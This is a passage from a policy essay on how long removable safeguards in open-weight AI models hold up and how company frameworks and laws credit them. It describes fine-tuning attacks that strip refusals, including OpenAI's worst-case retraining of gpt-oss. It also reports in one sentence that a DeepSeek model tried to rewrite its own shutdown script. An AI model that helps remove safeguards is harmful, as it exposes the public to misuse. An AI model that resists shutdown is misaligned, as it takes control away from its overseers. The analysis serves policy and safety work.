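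Criminals who work for money compare a model with their other tools. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, Microsoft, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of known software flaws, which suggests that attackers choose whatever pays best. A safeguard is therefore likely to divert them to other tools. If a gang could steal $10 million with the new model and $7 million with its existing tools, keeping the model from it prevents only $3 million of theft. If that extra $3 million is worth more to the gang than the cost of removing the safeguard, which was $63,440 in the earlier budget for a small team, the gang will pay and the safeguard will only postpone the theft.

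Small, determined groups will mostly wait or keep working. The anonymous cracker voices38 has removed Denuvo from at least 26 games. *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games* (VGC, 2026) reports that when Denuvo sued in September 2026, voices38 replied that everything would "continue as normal" and had already released more cracks since the company drew up its list. *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that another group with similar skills, DenuvOwO, instead announced that it was quitting after Denuvo's owner asked a court to help identify voices38. Fear of being identified seems to have made DenuvOwO quit, but someone who modifies a model privately has little reason for that fear. Terrorists may also use something else while they wait. The Decoder mentions a study of terrorist groups that got around the safeguards of commercial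 chatbots to plan attacks.

For a state with its own AI laboratories, a built-in safeguard probably does nothing. Such a state can train a model without one or have a professional team remove it. A poorer state might have to wait longer. States rarely reveal such work, so this judgement is based more on their resources than on any record of what they have done.

### What each month of delay avoids

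A simple model puts a value on the delay. Let h(i) be the harm that attackers would do with the unprotected model in month i after release, beyond what they could do with their existing tools. If the safeguard lasts d months and a substitute appears after T months, the harm avoided is

h(1) + h(2) + … + h(m)

where m is the smaller of d and T. The sum stops at T because attackers can use the substitute from then on.

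Suppose that attackers would do 10 units of harm a month, where a unit might be a million dollars lost to fraud. After six months banks improve their defences, and the harm falls to 2 units a month. A substitute appears after nine months. Without a safeguard, the release adds

(6 × 10) + (3 × 2) = 66 units

| Delay | Harm avoided | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 units | 15% |
| 3 months | 30 units | 45% |
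| 6 months | 60 units | 91% |
| 9 months or more | 66 units | 100% |

The first six months of delay are worth 10 units each and the next three are worth 2 each, so in this case a safeguard that lasts six months is almost as good as a permanent one.

This depends on the banks improving their defences by month 6 whether or not attacks have begun. If they start only once attacks begin, and need six months, a one-month delay also postpones the improvement by a month. All six expensive months still happen, so each of the first three months of delay avoids only 2 units. With a longer delay, the substitute arrives before the expensive months are over, and each further month avoids 10. By month 9, a six-month delay has avoided 36 units instead of 60.

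Uncertainty about the delay also affects its value. A safeguard that is equally likely to fail on the first day or to last a year has an average life of six months, but it avoids either nothing or 66 units, an average of 33. A safeguard certain to last six months would avoid 60. A developer who uses the average delay in the model will therefore overstate the benefit.

### A single catastrophic event

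The sums look different when the danger is one disaster, such as an engineered epidemic, instead of a stream of thefts. Suppose that the unprotected model creates a 1 per cent chance of disaster each month, falling to 0.2 per cent once defences improve at month 6. Over the nine months before a substitute appears, the total chance is

1 − (0.99⁶ × 0.998³) = 6.4 per cent

One month of delay reduces the chance of a disaster to 5.5 per cent and six months to 0.6 per cent, roughly the same proportions as before. But the months without a disaster don't compensate its victims if it happens later, so a decision-maker may set a limit on the chance itself. If the limit is 1 per cent, five months of delay aren't enough, because they leave a chance of 1.6 per cent, but six months are.

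The result changes more if the disaster is a planned attack. Imagine a group that needs two months to prepare an attack once it has the model and will attack only once. The attack has a 50 per cent chance of success before month 6 and a 10 per cent chance afterwards. If the developer never released the model, the group would use the substitute and attack in month 11, with a 10 per cent chance of success. The release therefore adds 40 percentage points to the chance of a successful attack. A one-month delay moves the attack from month 2 to month 3 and does not reduce this added risk, but a five-month delay moves it to month 7 and eliminates the added risk.

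Even a short delay is therefore worth something when the harm is steady. Against a patient group, a delay is worth nothing beyond the postponement itself unless it lasts until the defences are ready, which takes more than four months in this example.

### Twelve weeks of game sales

There is good evidence that temporary protection can be financially worthwhile. A Denuvo representative told Game Informer (2016) that somebody would always crack a game, and that the important thing was to secure the first weeks after its release. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, later measured the value of those weeks. He studied 86 games with Denuvo that went on sale on Steam, a large online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

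Comparing cracked games with uncracked ones could mislead, because pirates might go for the most popular games first. Volckmann looked for features that would predict an early crack and found none. Price and user ratings didn't explain the timing, as heise online's *Games* reports. He could therefore treat the date of a crack as largely a matter of luck, at least among games that interested the pirates, and compare revenue on that basis. App2Top gives his estimates by week:

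| When the first crack appears | Total revenue lost |
|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Close to zero |

A game that would have earned $50 million with its protection intact loses $10 million if it is cracked in the first week and $2.5 million if it is cracked after six weeks. Six weeks of protection therefore save three-quarters of the money at risk. TechSpot reports that Denuvo protected about 15 per cent of revenue on average across all the games.

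Publishers act as if they agree. McNally notes that they pay for Denuvo by subscription and that many quietly remove it after a couple of months of sales. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* explains that Volckmann also recommends dropping it after three months, because some customers dislike it and it can cause technical problems.

The benefit depends on the protection lasting that long, and lately it often hasn't. In 2026 voices38 cracked the game *Pragmata* in only a month, according to InternetUA's *Система Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026), and *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* lost its protection almost as soon as it went on sale. By Volckmann's estimates, a month of protection still saves a good part of the revenue, but protection that fails at launch saves almost none. A publisher that overestimates how long protection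 will last can cancel its subscription, but an AI developer that makes the same mistake can't recall the weights it has released.

### Which harms fade like sales

A game's sales fall after launch whether or not anyone cracks it. The most similar AI harms are those where the attacker's opportunity also shrinks with time. For example, a faked recording of a candidate is worth much less after the election. If a model is good at finding old, unnoticed flaws in widely used software, and defenders are already using similar models to find and fix those flaws, attackers who get the model later will find fewer left.

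A delay is also worth more against impatient people. Some video game players will buy a game rather than wait for someone to crack its copy protection. Someone who wants to harass a classmate this week may lose interest by next month, but a group that has planned an attack for two years probably won't.

Other harms continue at about the same rate for as long as the tools are available. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that open-weight image models already let people make deepfakes of others without their consent. A three-month delay would have spared the victims of those three months but done little for anyone targeted later.

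When attackers would use a model to exploit newly announced software flaws, the harm avoided grows steadily with the delay and doesn't level off after twelve weeks, as it does with game sales. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the security company Rapid7. But new flaws appear all the time, and each has its own first week. Keeping a model from attackers for three months protects people against its use on the flaws announced in those months, but not on flaws announced later.

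Attackers also use old flaws. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 flaws in the American government's catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used. The median gap between publication and confirmed use was 272 days, and for 47 per cent of the flaws it was more than a year. For about 23 per cent it was within a week, far below Rapid7's 71 per cent. The two figures may not be comparable, because a catalogue can confirm an attack long after it began. But if Heaton is roughly right, many owners leave known flaws open for years, and delaying a safeguard's removal by a few months won't change that.

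### Toner's adaptation buffer

In the examples above, most of the benefit comes from defences that improve during the delay. The policy researcher Helen Toner bases a strategy on these improvements in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that advanced AI could help terrorists with hacking or biological weapons, but doubts that governments can keep this ability from spreading for long.

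Toner's reason is that any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper, so a model able to help a novice with one particular weapon needs less equipment every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch the large enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute makes a similar point about real nuclear controls, which have been enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium.

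Toner proposes treating the gap between the leading models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), also urged more work on adaptation alongside efforts to restrict what AI can do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the gap in cyber ability as preparation time for defenders. In Toner's view, developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability, for instance by keeping new models private for a while, or researchers can forecast the ability earlier so that preparation starts sooner.

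A built-in safeguard belongs to the first approach, although it may provide only a small part of the time defenders have. Suppose a hosted model shows a dangerous ability in January, a company publishes an open-weight model with the same ability in May, and its safeguard lasts until June. Defenders have had five months, and the safeguard provided one of them. If their work takes four months, the extra month adds little. If it takes five, the safeguard gives them just enough time. If it takes two years, the month hardly matters unless they are close to finishing.

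Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too hard, particularly if several new threats arrive at once. She adds that the buffer could end without warning if someone finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She limits her argument to misuse by people because society has far less experience of adapting to AI systems that escape human control.

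### Software flaws, where finding outruns fixing

Cybersecurity offers a real-world test of this idea. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking ability. According to Just Security, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their software. Anthropic also uses its models to find flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reports them to the maintainers, who are often unpaid.

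After seven months of Anthropic's Glasswing, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws reported to them. The security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Between early September and early November, Anthropic's models produced 11,813 more findings while the ledger gained 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

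Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) shows a better figure, with 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, or 12 per cent. The ledger may be slower to record fixes. Even if all 629 patches came in the seven months since Glasswing began, that is only about 90 a month. At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take about four years, while open-weight models are only four to seven months behind. An extra month from a safeguard would allow about 90 more patches, or 2 per cent of the backlog.

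Human review is the bottleneck. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Anthropic has also sent thousands of reports to maintainers without that review, and some are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and assessed 34. Poireault reports that, of those 34, 19 weren't security flaws and six were of low severity.

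These figures probably make the defenders' position look worse than it is. Some of the backlog is false alarms, and some reports are only weeks old. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source projects, so it misses flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Those companies have large security teams. Anthropic says one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Early access seems to have helped well-staffed companies much more than volunteers.

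The order of repairs also matters. If attackers use only a small subset of flaws, as Tsarfaty and Begam found, defenders who fix the most dangerous ones first could prevent much of the harm long before they clear the backlog. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. The others may have been unattractive to attackers, or the patches may have arrived in time. VulnCheck's count doesn't show what attackers would do with a similar model of their own.

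After a patch is written, every user still has to install it. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were already using (Poireault, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, 2026). A safeguard that lasts one month would therefore fail before most organisations had installed a patch released on the same day as the model. In the meantime, a published patch can help attackers. GLM-5.3, for example, has already turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks.

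Defenders need strong models to do this work, but Thinking Machines notes that whenever access widens, more people also get a chance to misuse them. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint warning about AI. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the agencies believe that nobody can now reserve powerful hacking abilities for well-meaning users. If so, attackers can readily find substitutes, and a safeguard on any one model helps defenders very little.

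### Biological defences

Software companies can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but most biological defences require laboratories, factories or hospitals. Toner's suggestions include tighter screening of synthetic DNA orders, stockpiles of protective equipment, better outbreak detection, and vaccines or drugs that work against many related diseases. She offers them as a sketch, since she isn't a biosecurity specialist, but they show how widely the timescales vary.

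Companies that already screen DNA orders might tighten their checks within weeks. Buying and distributing masks for a whole country would probably take many months, and a network for detecting new diseases needs equipment and trained staff in many places. Vaccines take even longer. The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but they won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and manufacturers then needed many more months to produce enough doses for most of the world. Those vaccines also targeted one known virus, while a defence prepared before an attack has to cover many possible ones.

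If the better defences arrive after 24 months instead of six, and the substitute still appears after nine, harm in the value model continues at 10 units a month until the substitute arrives, for a total of 90. One month of delay then avoids 11 per cent of the total and six months avoid 67 per cent, down from 91. No length of delay changes the single-attack group's chance of success. Even if the safeguard never failed, the group would use the substitute and attack in month 11, before the new defences were ready.

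A safeguard could still provide time to finish work that began well before the release. Toner believed that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote. She cited OpenAI's safety report for its Deep Research system, which in early 2025 put the company's models "on the cusp" of giving such help. A two-year programme that started then would finish in early 2027, and a safeguard lasting three months on a model released in December 2026 could cover its last months. If the programme started on the release date instead, it would have 21 months left when the safeguard failed.

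## How company frameworks and the EU code count removable safeguards

A safeguard that lasts three months could help defenders who are almost ready, but developers' release policies rarely account for that benefit. Most large developers now publish a frontier safety framework, written rules that link a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it needs and to release decisions. A developer can assess a hosted model and its safeguards together, but for an open-weight model it has to choose which version to assess: the one it releases, the same one without the filters on the developer's servers, or one that a capable attacker has retrained.

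### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had usually estimated the harm from an open-weight release from how often the model refused unsafe requests, and they cite the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. This method gives refusals full credit because it tests only the version the developer releases.

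The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That budget is more than fifteen times the earlier figure of $63,440 for a small team.

The team worked on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They first trained it to refuse almost no unsafe requests, without much loss of general ability. They then trained it further in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist data, some of which a novice probably couldn't have assembled. For hacking, they used 264 security puzzles that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

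In biology, the results depended greatly on which version the team tested. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the researchers' human expert baseline of 20 per cent. On a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, it stayed below the experts even though the team had built training data for that skill.

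The researchers compared the retrained model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but on most tests an existing open-weight model already matched or nearly matched what gpt-oss scored before retraining.

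The hacking results hardly changed. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. No model completed the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. They think a well-equipped attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but that the number would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. European safe testers take the noise of an attack into account, and this is one of the few cases where the risk of being noticed also matters for an open-weight model.

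OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities people could already download, and this finding contributed to the decision to publish.

#### Why this amounts to zero credit

In the earlier notation, the team tried to estimate R₁, the marginal risk without the safeguard, and based its assessment on that. A safeguard that took the researchers a month to remove would therefore have received no more credit than one that took an hour. OpenAI also considers threat models and available safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, so the overall decision may have given the safeguard some credit even though the test gave it none.

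A developer can still count the full effect of a safeguard that survives such a test. If the team had failed to restore a dangerous ability within its budget, the scores would have stayed low. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss. To see whether this helped, the researchers trained away the refusals of both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a hosted model without the same cut, and compared them. The two had similar general ability and did about equally well in biology, so the cut made no visible difference. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* was much more thorough, which may be why it worked better.

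Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the worst case. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and an attacker who restored the missing biology documents might have gone further. The test also used the methods of 2025, while the weights will be available to people with better methods and AI agents. However, the researchers didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so gpt-oss probably looked more dangerous by comparison than it was.

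They also warn that small open-weight models may eventually reach the High level. They write that to keep releasing weights safely, developers will probably need new approaches, such as tamper-resistant training, and society will need better defences. But under a test that ignores delay, tamper resistance earns credit only if it defeats the strongest attack the developer can mount. Even the filtered biology models have withstood only an attack using about $136 of computing, far less than a million dollars.

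### Thinking Machines and the comparison with existing models

Thinking Machines took a similar approach to Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model it released in July 2026. Since Inkling wasn't among the most capable models, the company mainly assessed whether releasing its weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and ran a fine-tuning study to elicit the model's worst-case abilities. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

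The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes versions of the model in which Thinking Machines Lab suppressed refusals to estimate what it could do without safeguards. The card gives no attack budget or scores for these versions. It does give StrongREJECT scores, where higher means safer, for the released Inkling and eight other open and closed models, and all nine score between 98.0 and 99.8 per cent. Hossain and colleagues found at least one successful attack on every open-weight model they tested, so near-perfect refusal scores at release are a poor guide to how long refusals last. Thinking Machines Lab advises companies that use Inkling to add their own filters rather than rely on its refusals alone.

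Under the company's policy, extra time is useful, but it comes from postponing the release of the weights. A developer can first offer monitored access, let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, or admit only vetted defenders, and then widen access when the evidence supports it. This delay is much more dependable than the delay from a built-in safeguard, because the developer decides when it ends and can extend it if defenders need longer.

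Wallace and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up when each release is judged only by its marginal risk. Suppose a rule lets each new model score up to two points higher than the best existing open-weight model on a test of dangerous ability. Ten releases could then raise the best score by 20 points without any developer breaking the rule. With at least seven Chinese developers releasing capable models, ten releases might not take long. The researchers therefore recommend considering the total risk as well as the increase from each release.

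Developers also have to compare new and older models on the same terms. If a developer tests its new model with refusals intact and compares it with older models whose refusals people have removed, the new one will look safer than it is. Comparing both without refusals avoids this. But if an older model has a safeguard that nobody has yet removed, the public doesn't yet have access to that model's dangerous ability, and a developer that counts the ability as available will underestimate what the new release adds.

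### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company evaluates downloadable weights separately from its website and programming interface. The policy covers the same four areas that the EU's code of practice singles out: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

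DeepSeek places each model in a tier for each area by comparing it with existing models. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a report from the technology outlet Zhidongxi, gives the conditions:

| Tier | Model's level in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models | A red-line analysis, strict mitigations, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
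| L3 | At or above the leading models | No publication unless the red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin |

A red line is a level of risk that the company won't accept, and the safety margin is the gap between that level and the risk that remains after safeguards. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers measures that still work after release. This could favour built-in safeguards over filters on a server, but it sets no minimum time that they must last, so a refusal that someone can train away in five minutes could technically qualify because it works on the day of release.

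#### Missing filters or modified weights

The tests "without guardrails" appear to remove only the filters on DeepSeek's servers. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report in the business newspaper Yicai, describes tests without service-layer safeguards, as do TechNode and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). None of these accounts mentions tests on weights fine-tuned to remove refusals.

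Removing the filters alone can substantially change how a model behaves. About a week before the policy appeared, according to ChinaTechNews, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 per cent with them. But an attacker who downloads the model can also change its weights, and a test that leaves the weights unchanged gives trained refusals full credit.

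DeepSeek also considers a model's inclinations. Its testers first ask what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and then whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 reports that DeepSeek distinguishes between being able to deceive people and being inclined to. That distinction is useful for a hosted model, but fine-tuning can change an open-weight model's inclinations while leaving its abilities intact. An assessor should therefore be reluctant to count a lack of inclination as protection against deliberate misuse of an open-weight model.

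Refusals could put a model in the wrong tier. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test only because it refused to answer. If DeepSeek counted refusals as failures, a highly capable model might be placed in L1 and avoid the stricter checks. DeepSeek could prevent this by testing a version without refusals, as OpenAI did.

#### A threshold that moves

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a set of hacking tests and the leading hosted models score 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 belongs in L2. If a rival publishes a model that scores 70 before DeepSeek decides whether to release its own, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1, and the company can publish it without a committee vote. The lower level makes sense if the rival's model has no effective safeguard and is therefore a substitute for DeepSeek's. If the rival's model has a strong safeguard, DeepSeek would be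 releasing an ability that the public didn't yet have.

At the top tier, a committee could in principle use the safety margin to give a removable safeguard partial credit. If it expected the safeguard to last six months, it might judge the remaining risk to be lower, while leaving some margin in case the safeguard failed early. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement without fixed numerical limits, and hasn't promised to publish its analyses of the margin, as ChinaTechNews points out. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much credit the safeguard had received.

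The policy's status is also uncertain. The news site Guancha (观察者网) reports in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, a day after it went up. Its account of the contents relies on copies that social media users had saved. Guancha does not explain the withdrawal, which might mean anything from a correction to a change of plan.

### Models trained with less hacking knowledge

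If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, its options include pausing the release, switching to another version of the model and removing the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Other Chinese developers had already begun to limit what their models could do. Tencent released the open-weight model Hy4 on 4 November 2026, after removing material on reverse engineering, penetration testing and developing exploits (working methods of using a software flaw to attack a system) from its training data. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) adds that Moonshot had limited the offensive hacking ability of its newest model in October. Alibaba has announced similar measures, according to 观察者网.

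If filtering works as well for hacking as it did for biology, these releases deserve more credit than ones that rely on refusals. Casper and colleagues left open whether it does, and the announcements don't include enough evidence to tell. Material about exploits is also easier to find than specialist biology data, so an attacker might restore the missing ability with less effort.

A low score at release shows only that Hy4 is less dangerous when people don't modify it. Tencent could provide better evidence by publishing two sets of scores, one for Hy4 as released and one after a capable team has tried to restore its hacking ability. If the second set stayed low, the filtering would earn credit even under OpenAI's test.

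### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The 2025 frameworks of the three large American developers deal mostly with hosted models, so their treatment of removable safeguards must partly be inferred. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model at the High level. It doesn't set a minimum time that a safeguard must hold. The gpt-oss study shows how OpenAI applied the framework to an open-weight model. The company tested whether the model would reach High after retraining, so that it wouldn't have to depend on safeguards.

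The same edition allows for substitutes by letting OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI described newer controls on 18 November 2026, and 刘 reports that the company had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Such a pause happens before anyone outside the company has the weights.

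Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without adequate protection. As models approach these levels, the framework calls for stronger security against theft of the weights, because a thief could remove the safeguards. The same reasoning weighs strongly against publishing such a model's weights, since anyone could then remove the safeguards. Applied consistently, it gives removable safeguards no credit at the critical levels. Below those levels, Google can publish weights, as it does with Gemma, and the framework requires much less of the safeguards.

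Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, bases its restrictions on what a model would allow people to do. If the model would provide significant help towards a catastrophic attack, Meta keeps it within a small research team until safeguards have reduced the risk. If it would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned form of release, Meta stops development. A filter on Meta's servers could therefore count only for a hosted model. A built-in safeguard might also count for a downloadable model, but the framework doesn't specify how long it would have to last. An attack that people could already carry out with another model wouldn't meet the "uniquely" condition.

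### Mandatory testing and the open letter

By PPC Land's count, 77 organisations signed an open letter on 24 July 2026 defending open-weight models. The signatories, including Nvidia, urged policymakers not to restrict these models (Quartz, 2026). The letter followed reports that American officials were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models.

Anthropic declined to sign and published its own position three days later under the name of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. It also wants mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei considers open-weight models potentially riskier because developers have less control over them.

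According to Amodei, the letter's signatories believe that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. If they are right, R₁ may be low enough that the developer could publish the model even with c at zero. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while defenders would need years. In that case, whether a dangerous model can be released depends much more on its safeguards.

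Testing could help settle the disagreement, but only if the rules say which version to test. Anthropic wants tests to show whether open-weight models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it, and mentions promising research on training models in separable parts. It does not say in advance how much credit safeguards should get. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for governments that calls for tests of catastrophic risk, outside evaluators and disclosure of the results. Refusals would get full credit if a law required tests only on the model as released, but none if it required tests on a retrained version, as in the gpt-oss study. A law could also require testers to record how long retraining took, so that regulators could base partial credit on that time.

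### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could do widespread harm. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from these duties. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply, though Meta declined to sign it that year. The code's safety chapter deals with removable safeguards more directly than most company frameworks do.

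Signatories must use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes fine-tuning attacks. They must also consider how they release the model, so a refusal that is strong enough for a model hosted on OpenAI's servers may be too weak for one that can be downloaded. The code doesn't specify how many hours, dollars or attempts a safeguard has to withstand, so two signatories could judge the same safeguard differently. A developer that tested 100 steps of fine-tuning and another that tested 10,000 could both describe their safeguards as sufficiently robust.

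Signatories must then decide whether the risk is acceptable with a safety margin that accounts for the chance that people might circumvent or deactivate the safeguards. A developer that expected a safeguard to last six months couldn't prudently rely on all six. The margin must also account for tests that understate the model's abilities, as any test probably does if the attackers stop after a few hundred steps.

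Before release, each signatory sends the AI Office a report that compares the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when the model is "fully elicited", meaning testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. This is close to reporting R₀ and R₁. The developer must also justify the release and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. For an open-weight model with a temporary safeguard, the first public removal of the safeguard is an obvious condition to include.

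When that condition occurs, the developer must update its report, but two of the responses that the AI Office lists, withdrawal and recall, would work only for a hosted model. One suggested safeguard is more practical for open-weight developers, who can widen access gradually and keep the weights private at first.

The code's rule on substitutes is less careful. Signatories don't have to protect a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. Like DeepSeek's tiers, the rule compares only capabilities, so the exemption applies whether or not the public model has an effective safeguard.

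European rules can also treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of the new version. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest doing so when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The fine-tuning attack on the filtered biology models used about 0.2 per cent of the original computing, far below that threshold. Even above it, an anonymous attacker would probably ignore a provider's duties.

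### What California requires developers to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and judge whether the safeguards are adequate before they deploy a model. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

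The law's definition of deployment covers making a model available for others to modify or copy, so it includes publishing weights. But the law lets developers decide how much credit to give a safeguard. One company could give refusals full credit and another could give them none, and both would comply if they described their methods and followed them. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that advertised a safeguard as permanent after its own staff had removed it would risk a penalty.

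Many open-weight models may fall outside the law altogether. Inkling uses 41 billion of its parameters for each token. By the earlier estimate of 6 × P × D operations, it would reach the Californian threshold only after training on

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 41 billion) ≈ 407 trillion tokens

Developers that publish their training token counts have usually reported tens of trillions. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, which such a model would reach at about 41 trillion tokens. A developer could therefore be required to give the EU a detailed account of a safeguard while having no obligation to California.

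### The credit under each policy

The table covers safeguards that an attacker can eventually remove from the weights. Where a policy does not specify how to credit these safeguards, the entry gives the most likely reading.

| Policy or position | Version of the model that matters | Credit for a removable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss test, 2025 | Retrained by a strong attacker | None for delay; full for any loss of ability that survives the attack |
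| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Not fixed for open weights | Some, if the safeguard reduces severe risk enough; no minimum duration |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Depends on the model's capability level | Probably none at critical levels |
| Meta's framework, February 2025 | The planned form of release | Possible, with no set duration |
| Thinking Machines' policy, July 2026 | With refusals suppressed and after fine-tuning | None for refusals; time comes from staged release |
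| DeepSeek's summary, December 2026 | Without server filters, apparently with weights unmodified | None for filters; up to full for trained refusals |
| Tencent's Hy4, November 2026 | Trained on filtered data | Unstated; depends on how hard the ability is to restore |
| Anthropic's position, July 2026 | Not specified | Whatever mandatory tests support |
| Open letter, July 2026 | Not specified | None needed if openness favours defenders |
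| EU code of practice, 2025 | With safeguards, and fully elicited | Partial, according to robustness under attack, less a safety margin |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's choice | The developer's choice, which large developers must explain |

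## How export rules treat protections that can be removed

Export officials have long dealt with products that a foreign buyer could alter or take apart. In the United States, the Commerce Department controls goods with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations, and the State Department licenses most weapons. Some of their rules already credit protections that a determined buyer could defeat.

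### Encryption that users can't easily change

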